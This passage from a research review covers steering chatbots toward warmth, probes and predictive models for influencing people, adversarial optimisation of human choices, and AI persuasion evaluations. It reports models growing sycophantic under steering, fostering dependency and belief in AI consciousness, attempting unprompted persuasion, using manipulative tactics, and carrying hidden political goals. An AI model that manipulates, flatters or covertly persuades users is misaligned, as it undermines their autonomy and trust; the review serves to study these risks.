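Researchers can also use a system prompt to instruct a chatbot to be warm. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) used prompts alone to set warmth at minimal, medium and maximal levels in an experiment with 133 participants. Kirk and colleagues preferred a vector because they wanted finer control over the strength of the treatment and didn't want participants to be able to undo it by asking.

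On a 10-point scale scored by another model, each one-unit increase in steering strength (λ) raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in prompt wording raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The steered model was a Llama and the prompted models were not, so the gap may reflect the difference in models as well as the difference in method.

The test of resistance to user requests is more convincing. Simulated users asked the chatbot partway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to "act more like a tool". The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, while prompted models' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5. The unsteered Llama also changed its manner when asked, so the vector must account for the stability. The researchers ran this test at λ = ±1.5, beyond the range used in the main trials, so it doesn't establish how well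 weaker steering resists such requests.

This stability keeps the treatment constant in an experiment, but it would deprive ordinary users of control over the chatbot. Someone who found a companion chatbot too intimate could ask it to stop, with no effect.

### The trials

Kirk and colleagues applied their vector to layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B. They used "relationship-seeking" to mean humour, a display of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at seven settings of λ from −1.5 to +1.5. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. The team then used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the main trials.

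The vector also changed the model's sycophancy, which the researchers weren't targeting. The average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. On most of 12 standard benchmarks, the model stayed within 2 to 5% of its normal performance for λ between −1 and +1. Participants with a warm model were probably also talking to a more agreeable one, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness.

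The repeated-exposure trial recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. Both trials also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, using a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

The table gives the results for the four-week trial. Each figure is the average for the two positive settings of λ minus the average for the two negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

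| Outcome | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.40 |
| Likeability | +5.44 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 |
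| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 |

These figures compare models steered in opposite directions. A company that added warmth to an ordinary chatbot would start somewhere near the middle, so the effects would probably be smaller.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking and found that scores rose by 0.95 points a year on the 10-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. Developers had therefore already moved towards the most engaging level without using this vector.

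People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold models. A developer who collected ratings only after a first conversation, as is usual in preference training, would overestimate how much people value warmth.

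### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep playing without enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking through ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

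Sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, and faster with warmer models, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.045). The sense of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. The researchers interpret this as wanting that persists while liking declines. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen says that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

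The interpretation is plausible, but the measure is fragile. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both access to the models and a paid daily task. Losing the pay could explain part of the general rise, but not why people with warm models were sadder than people with cold ones, because everyone was paid the same. On average, the warm models were still more engaging than the cold ones on the last day, so participants had not come to dislike them.

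The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. This pattern was more common with warm models, with one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed their feelings with the model. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their wanting rose slightly counts the same as someone in real distress. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many people became dependent.

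At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot before the researchers shut it down, and 44% did. The rate didn't differ significantly between the warm and cold groups, partly because many people with the coldest model also said goodbye. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% at the other settings.

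Talking to a warm model for a month had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, also not significant. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm, but a few people could still have been seriously harmed. Warm models lifted mood by 2.53 points just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed their feelings ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy.

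Memory of past conversations had almost no effect on any of this, although participants clearly noticed it. Even without memory, they thought warm models were more personalised.

### A change of belief without an argument

The result on consciousness bears most directly on belief. Belief in AI consciousness ended up nearly 5 points higher among people who talked to warm models, even though the conversations were about personal problems or UK policy and the researchers didn't instruct the model to convince anyone that AI is conscious. In the political persuasion study described earlier, by contrast, the model argued for a position, and participants could at least try to inspect its arguments. Most participants continued to think that AI isn't conscious, and a single session made no significant difference a month later (+0.88 points).

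The chatbot probably changed people's beliefs about AI through its manner. When a chatbot expresses emotion and refers to its own experiences, people can take this as evidence about the chatbot, and some seem to have done so and generalised to AI as a whole. Kirk and colleagues also tested whether discussions with the model changed participants' moral judgments or led them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They reserved those results for a separate paper, so the published trials don't establish whether a warmer chatbot is better at persuading people of other things.

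### Steering towards flattery and persuasion

Other work has steered models towards flattering or persuasive traits, mostly without human participants. Anthropic's *persona vectors* method, which many later papers adapt, automatically finds the direction for a trait such as sycophancy from a written description of the trait.

It is less clear whether a vector isolates flattery, because agreeing with a user's mistake looks much like agreeing with a correct statement in the output. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that its steering direction overlapped about equally with the activations behind each kind of agreement, so steering against flattery may also make a model less willing to accept what is true. Steering might also just make a model more inclined to answer "Agree". To check for this, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeated its multiple-choice tests with the options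 in reverse order. It also compared its vector with random ones of the same size. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction for giving in when a user pushes back, and found none that worked in either model.

Steering has done even less to make models persuade on their own initiative. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model discuss claims with a simulated user who doubted the claims, and counted how often the model tried to change the user's mind without being asked. They steered it with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and with one built from 36 pairs of persuasive and non-persuasive replies. None of the vectors consistently increased the number of attempts, although the first three visibly changed the model's character.

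When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on truthful arguments about harmless topics, however, its attempts to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. The test covered only one small model and measured attempts rather than success, but it still suggests that a trait vector can change how a chatbot sounds without changing what it tries to do.

Chia and colleagues at HTX, a Singapore government agency, built chatbots with traits that could harm a person in crisis, such as treating the crisis as final. They tested these "dark" models on messages from mental-health datasets, used GPT-4o as the judge, and drew on the results to develop protective system prompts. Simulation was a good choice here because it exposed no distressed person to the models, but it means that the harm is GPT-4o's estimate.

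### Reading persuasion from activations

A model's activations can also be used to estimate, during a conversation, whether persuasion is working. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it read persuasive dialogues. One probe predicted whether the listener was persuaded, and others estimated the listener's personality and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. About 100 dialogues of each type, all written by GPT-4o, were enough to train them.

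The team then tried the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The success probe did best around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people usually said whether they would give. In dialogues between two GPT models, the useful signal came in the last turn or two. Simulated listeners were therefore persuaded at a different point from real ones, and a persuader who practised only on them could learn the wrong timing.

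The probe made mistakes. In one conversation, its estimated chance of success correctly fell sharply when the listener refused, but then rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to write additional examples of failed persuasion for the charity test, so its data was not purely human.

The personality results were mixed, and no method was best across all traits. Estimates of very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would refuse to donate, but high agreeableness didn't identify those who would donate. In one example from the paper, estimated neuroticism was highest when the person declined to give, so the probe may have been detecting the refusal rather than a lasting trait. Jaipersaud and colleagues warn that links between personality and strategy could help someone target particular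 psychological profiles, but with results this uncertain, such targeting would be unreliable.

A deployer could in principle combine the two methods by using a probe to detect resistance and adjusting λ in response, but none of these studies did so.

### What a deployer would gain

The vector affects users only through the chatbot's words, and a prompt, a fine-tuned model or a human writer could produce the same words with the same effect. Kirk and colleagues' dose-response curves therefore describe how people respond to a style of conversation. People at the same steering strength λ reacted very differently, so the curves don't show that anyone can set a person's attachment by choosing λ.

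The case for repurposing steering vectors depends on whether they work better than the alternatives, and the evidence is mixed. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best steering method made all three models tested express persona traits more strongly than prompting did. But Lambert reports that fine-tuning on personality data outperforms steering. Fine-tuning can have the same side effects as steering. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found that training chatbots for warmth reduced their accuracy by as much as 30% and made them 40% more likely to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs. Sycophancy seems to increase with warmth, whichever method produces the warmth.

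Steering is reversible and adjustable. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it usually needs less data than fine-tuning and little computing power to apply. Unlike a system prompt, a steering vector contains no written instructions for a user to extract. The most important advantage for influencing users is that a company would have only one number, λ, to optimise. It could run an ordinary A/B test of different values and keep the one that held users' attention longest, without training a reward model on tens of thousands of conversations. It could even choose a value for each user. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so anyone who only rents a commercial model through its standard interface cannot use it.

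Public examples of steering in products are mostly demonstrations and proposals. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with an exaggerated interest in the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), some of them at Google, tested a prototype that let 14 people steer a chatbot towards their own preferences, such as budget or luxury restaurants. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests training a vector for each advertiser, for example to make text more sophisticated for a luxury brand, but only as future work. The British and Singaporean government bodies involved in these studies used steering for research. No company is publicly known to sell a chatbot that it steers to influence users. This is weak evidence that none does, because users who see only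 the replies could not tell whether a steering vector, a prompt or fine-tuning had shaped them.

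## Predictive models of people and inputs optimised against them

An operator cannot add a steering vector to a person's thoughts, but can get some of the same control from outside. The operator records how people respond to different inputs, fits a model that predicts the response, and searches for an input that should produce the wanted one. If f(x, z) is the predicted chance that a person with history z responds to input x as wanted, the operator sends

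$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x, z)$$

where X is the set of inputs the operator can choose from. An input can be a sentence, an image or a reward. If the model ignores z, everyone gets the same input.

Using a reward model to pick the best of 12 political replies was a small search of this kind. Researchers have run much larger searches, but to influence simpler responses than a political opinion, such as which button someone presses or how strongly part of the brain reacts. Success depends on how accurate the predictor is, including on the unusual inputs that a search tends to find.

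### How well models predict people

The broadest predictor is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024) and published in Nature the following year. They rewrote data from 160 psychology experiments as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on that text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10 million responses from about 60,000 people, according to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of the project. Centaur predicts participants' behaviour better than the original Llama and psychologists' existing models do. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that this advantage extended to tasks absent from the training data.

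Much of the criticism is about whether predicting behaviour explains it. Someone who only wants to steer people doesn't need an explanation. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that hidden regularities in the dataset may contribute to Centaur's success, and those could disappear when the inputs change. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects information about individual differences, so it is probably a better guide to participants in general than to how any one of them differs.

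A simulation of a particular person, built from information about them, is sometimes called a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers put different parts of this material into a language model's prompt (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) and told it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again, to measure how consistent their own answers were.

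The table gives the share of answers predicted correctly on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The prompts never contained the answers to be predicted.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
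| The same, with an open model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a person's demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. The study is better known for a figure of 85%, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and other papers quote from an earlier version. That figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. On the current numbers, always giving the most common answer would score 75% by the same measure.

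When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining 20% is equivalent to about 24 minutes of conversation, and a chatbot may well store more than that from a frequent user.

The interview and survey didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by 0.27 on average with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated population was also more uniform and more partisan than the real one. Attitudes correlated with political ideology at 0.57 in the simulation with demographics alone, 0.38 with the interview and survey, and 0.26 among the participants. A campaign that relied on such a simulation would overestimate how much it could infer about people from their politics.

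*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a way to predict groups' answers without interviewing anyone. It uses a language model small enough to run on a laptop to adjust a conventional estimate. The method got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the published national figure were used instead.

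### Trying out policies and messages on simulated people

Researchers already use simulated people to study policies. *Conditional Endorsement* simulated how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. It also lists simulations of a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents and of measures against vaccine hesitancy. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), the researchers gave simulated survey respondents the information available on a given date and compared the forecasts of consumer confidence with the official index. Park and colleagues mention product development as another application. An advertiser could test slogans in the same way.

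The evidence is mixed on whether simulations can be used to predict which slogan will work best. Across the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 when the model had the interview and survey, but they were about five times too large (eight times with demographics alone). Uniform exaggeration would leave the ranking unchanged. But in the one experiment where real people showed almost no effect, the demographic simulation produced a significant positive effect and the survey simulation a significant negative one.

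Competing versions of a message usually differ very little, as Meta's adverts did, so a tester would often be using the simulation where it is least reliable. A simulation may be good enough to rule out a terrible slogan but not to choose between two decent ones. Five experiments are also too few to establish how reliable the ranking would be elsewhere.

### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, took the method all the way from prediction to steering real people. They first trained a small recurrent neural network to predict a participant's next action. The network keeps an internal state z, which it updates at every step t:

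$$z_t = F_\theta(z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, o_t), \qquad P(a_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W z_t)$$

Here a is the participant's action, r is the reward it earned, and o is what is on the screen. The function F and the weights W come from training on records of people playing normally, and softmax turns the network's output into a probability for each possible action.

The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary chose the rewards or the images on the screen, and earned its own reward when the simulated participant did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people. The researchers tested the adversary on human participants only after this training.

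In the simplest task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when their choice paid. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

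The adversary did this mainly by assigning rewards to the other square when the person was likely to choose the target, so the person never saw them. One simulated participant tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, and the adversary placed the other square's rewards on those next trials.

The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common image but not when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change the order of the images but not the number of each, and it received no information about the participant's performance. It spread the rare images across the task but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

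In the third task, people played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send any amount to a trustee, played by the adversary. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee could return any share of it. There was no fixed budget, but a trustee that kept too much would discourage people from investing.

One version of the adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, played against 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, played against 155 people and produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than random repayment did. Both versions used the same model of how people invest, one to exploit them and the other to treat them fairly.

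The biographical simulations did not improve predictions in games like this one, but a network with at most ten units, trained on people playing the game itself, could steer people. For this kind of steering, records of the relevant behaviour seem to be more useful than biographical information.

A predictor isn't always needed. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition on the two-option task, with the same limit of 25 rewards for each option. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that beat all the others, a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity. The target option gave rewards at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals, and the pattern broke off when the participant tried the alternative. Participants chose the target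 69.8% of the time. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6.

The learned adversary was therefore no stronger than a hand-written rule based on a good hunch about psychology, although the two studies used different participants. Its advantage is automation, since the same procedure found a strategy for each of Dezfouli and colleagues' three tasks without anyone having to think of one. The competition organisers' own paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models shaped behaviour in the task most successfully, which is hard to reconcile with the hand-written rule's win.

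All of these effects are on choices within a short game. The participants had no earlier opinion about the squares and little more than a few cents at stake. *Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closer to ordinary influence because its adversary gave advice. The adversary was a member of a team of people answering questions, and it planned when to tell the truth and when to lie using a model of how much influence the team gave each member.

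### Sentences and images optimised for the brain

The response can also be a brain signal. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, had five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The target was the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. The researchers ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an older language model, and fitted a weighted sum of its activations h(x) to the brain responses:

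$$\hat{y}(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

This works like a probe, but it predicts a human reader's brain response from a language model's activations. Its predictions for new sentences correlated with the real responses at 0.38, where noise in the scans limits any model to about 0.56. Tuckute and colleagues searched 1.8 million existing sentences for those whose activations gave a very high or very low prediction, rather than using w to steer the language model.

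The study used 250 sentences with a high predicted response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will.", and 250 with a low one, such as "We were sitting on the couch." In three new participants, the response to the high group was 85.7% above that for ordinary sentences, and the response to the low group was 97.5% below it. When four other participants read the sentences in blocks of a single kind, the differences were smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%. The direction was the same in both experiments, but the size of the effect depends on how the sentences are presented.

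The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The researchers had found sentences that make the language network work harder, but there is no reason to think readers find them more convincing.

Later studies did the same with images. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) started from random noise and adjusted it over 2,500 steps to maximise the predicted response of a chosen visual region. They tested images for five regions on four people whose data had not been used to build the predictor. Three of the regions responded significantly more to images made for them than to images made for other regions.

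*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) targeted the amygdala, which is not mainly a visual region and plays a part in anxiety and depression. Six new participants looked at 325 images. Those optimised to raise the amygdala's response, mostly faces with strong expressions, produced a stronger response than the photographs from which the search had started. Those optimised to lower it had no significant effect (p = 0.088). The optimised images also did no better than the photographs that the predictor had ranked highest among 72,000. A stronger response to a smiling face does not establish a lasting change in mood, let alone in what someone wants.

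### Changing what people see

Images can also be optimised to affect people's judgments. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. In their three main experiments, each with about 390 people, the maximum change to each pixel ranged from 2 to 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and, with no time limit, picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Google DeepMind (2024), where some of the researchers worked, says that neither version looked anything like a cat and that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

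In the experiment where participants had to choose between two false categories, they chose the one the perturbation favoured 52% of the time at its smallest size, where chance is 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger perturbations had more effect on people, but even with the largest, they rarely misidentified the picture when asked directly what it showed. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that even a weak bias could matter across a population. They leave open whether the method could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, which would be much closer to changing a belief.

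Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used models of individual people to generate images. They collected 116,715 judgments of ambiguous handwritten digits from 246 people. Adapting a network to one person's answers made it about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the whole group. They then brought 18 people into the laboratory, fitted a network to each, and generated digits intended to look like, say, a 3 to one member of a pair and a 5 to the other.

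The personalised images split a pair of people between the two intended digits 3 percentage points more often than the general set of ambiguous digits did. Among those splits, the share in the intended direction was 12 points higher. Knowing the individual helped here but added little in the political persuasion study. A likely reason is that each person had already given about 500 answers on this task, while few people ever give 500 measured reactions to political arguments.

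### How errors in the predictor limit the search

Any of these searches can exploit errors in its predictor, as Meta's ad-writing model did with its reward model. To see how much this costs, suppose the predicted effect f is the true effect g plus an independent error e, and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The true effect to expect from an input with prediction f is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid f] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, f$$

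where σ_g and σ_e are the standard deviations of the effects and the errors. If these are equal, the chosen input delivers on average half of what the model predicts. That is disappointing but still useful. The real trouble comes with inputs unlike the training data. If σ_e is five times σ_g for such inputs, they deliver only 4% of the predicted effect. They will also crowd the top of the ranking, because large errors produce the most extreme predictions.

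The shortfall with real people was mild in Dezfouli and colleagues' two-square task. The adversary got simulated participants to choose the target 76.4% of the time and real ones 70%, so it kept about three-quarters of its predicted gain over an even split. The researchers suggest that part of the shortfall came from differences between the people used for training and for testing. Training against the wrong kind of predictor reduced the effect far more. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, reached only 58.1% when they ran it on the network fitted to human choices.

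Tuckute and colleagues had more trouble when they edited sentences to raise or lower the predicted response than when they chose existing ones. The edited sentences often resembled lists of words, which the predictor had not been trained on. In two participants, sentences edited to raise the language network's response increased it by 57%, but those meant to lower it did not. With images, the changes can be too faint for people to notice. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used such noise to probe models of the visual brain, and notes that its effect on real brain responses is unknown.

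Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the search close to familiar inputs, as Wei and colleagues did with an image generator that kept the digits looking like handwriting. Chen and colleagues checked candidate images with a second predictor that had not guided the search. But a search confined to familiar inputs may find nothing much stronger than what people already encounter, which could be why the optimised amygdala images only matched the best photographs.

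The other remedy, which Dezfouli and colleagues propose, is to test the chosen inputs on people, add the results to the training data and repeat until the desired behaviour appears. In their two-square game, each person gives 100 clear responses in one sitting. None of the game, brain or image experiments tried this with political beliefs or lasting preferences, where each person gives only one or two noisy measurements and it takes months to find out whether a change lasts. A social network or chatbot company has enough users to attempt it, but a psychology laboratory usually has too few participants.

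## Persuasion evaluations and how far their results carry into ordinary life

Researchers run persuasion evaluations to find out how much influence a model could have. The evaluations record which beliefs changed and what was said beforehand, and anyone who wants to optimise messages for their effect on political beliefs needs such records. By 2026 the best models were beating champion debaters in these evaluations. In November of that year, however, a field experiment found that a chatbot with a hidden political goal had barely changed the views of people who used it for eight weeks.

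### From refusal tests to randomised trials

The cheapest evaluations need no human participants. A refusal benchmark sends a model a fixed set of requests to manipulate or deceive someone and counts how often it complies. Developers can rerun the benchmark on every new version, but it measures only whether a model will try to manipulate or deceive, and a model that always tries may still fail to persuade anyone.

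Some evaluations simulate a conversation by having a second model play the user. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on both simulated and real people, so their results give some idea of how well simulated users can stand in for real ones. When they told the model to use manipulative tactics in discussions of public policy, it used at least one in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which could be harsher when no real person would read the replies. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the rate by a factor of about two, and would not have learned whether the tactics worked.

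In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to manipulate them or to help manipulate others. They can find weaknesses that benchmark designers didn't anticipate. But the examples they collect don't show how often such failures occur, and because the specialists are looking for manipulation, their reactions are weak evidence of how it would affect people who aren't.

Anthropic analyzed 250,000 real American conversations with its chatbot Claude from the last week of September 2026. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that about 5.75% of them touched on politics, public policy or social issues in any way, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures indicate how often a chatbot has a chance to influence someone's politics, but not what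 anyone believed before or after.

Only a randomised trial with people can measure a change in belief and attribute it to the model. It is also the most expensive kind of test, since researchers have to recruit and pay thousands of participants. Most trials are survey experiments, in which people are paid to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot they have never used and answer questions immediately afterwards.

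### How a test becomes training data

Each conversation in a trial leaves a transcript c and a measured change of opinion Δ, the rating afterwards minus the rating before. These are enough to train a reward model. One simple way is to find the parameters θ of the reward model r that make

$$\sum_i \big(r_\theta(c_i) - \Delta_i\big)^2$$

as small as possible. The 2025 political persuasion study did something similar with the conversations from its first experiment.

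When a laboratory measures how dangerous a persuasive model is, it also creates data that could be used to build a more persuasive one. Researchers have handled this in different ways. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could train a persuasion model on transcripts labelled with outcomes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, put their participants' conversations on a public website.

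In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the prompts that made their chatbot manipulative. They argued that a simple hidden goal had worked about as well as their detailed list of tactics, so the risk lay in the goal rather than in the wording of the prompts. Withholding data may slow down outsiders who have none of their own, but it makes little difference to a company that can survey its own users.

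### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 study, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a persuader, either a person or one of six AI models. Participants weren't told which. The researchers instructed the models to argue using information. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

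The human persuaders included skilled people with strong reasons to try. One group had won places through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each group won £1,000, except among the ordinary members of the public. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with their effect relative to the AI's.

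The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

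AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policies. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. In the experiments with the public, the tournament winners and the debaters, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

The researchers coached debaters for eight hours, giving them the kind of data that a reward model learns from. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

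Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds on each, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't establish which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because coached debaters matched the slowed AI with only four or five claims per conversation, a figure implied by the reported gain from coaching.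 Each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose them better.

The test conditions also favored the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and canvassers working by text could not use their voice or physical presence. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results may not apply to friends or doctors, whom people already trust.

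### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to the charity. Compared with participants who had chatted about something else, those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

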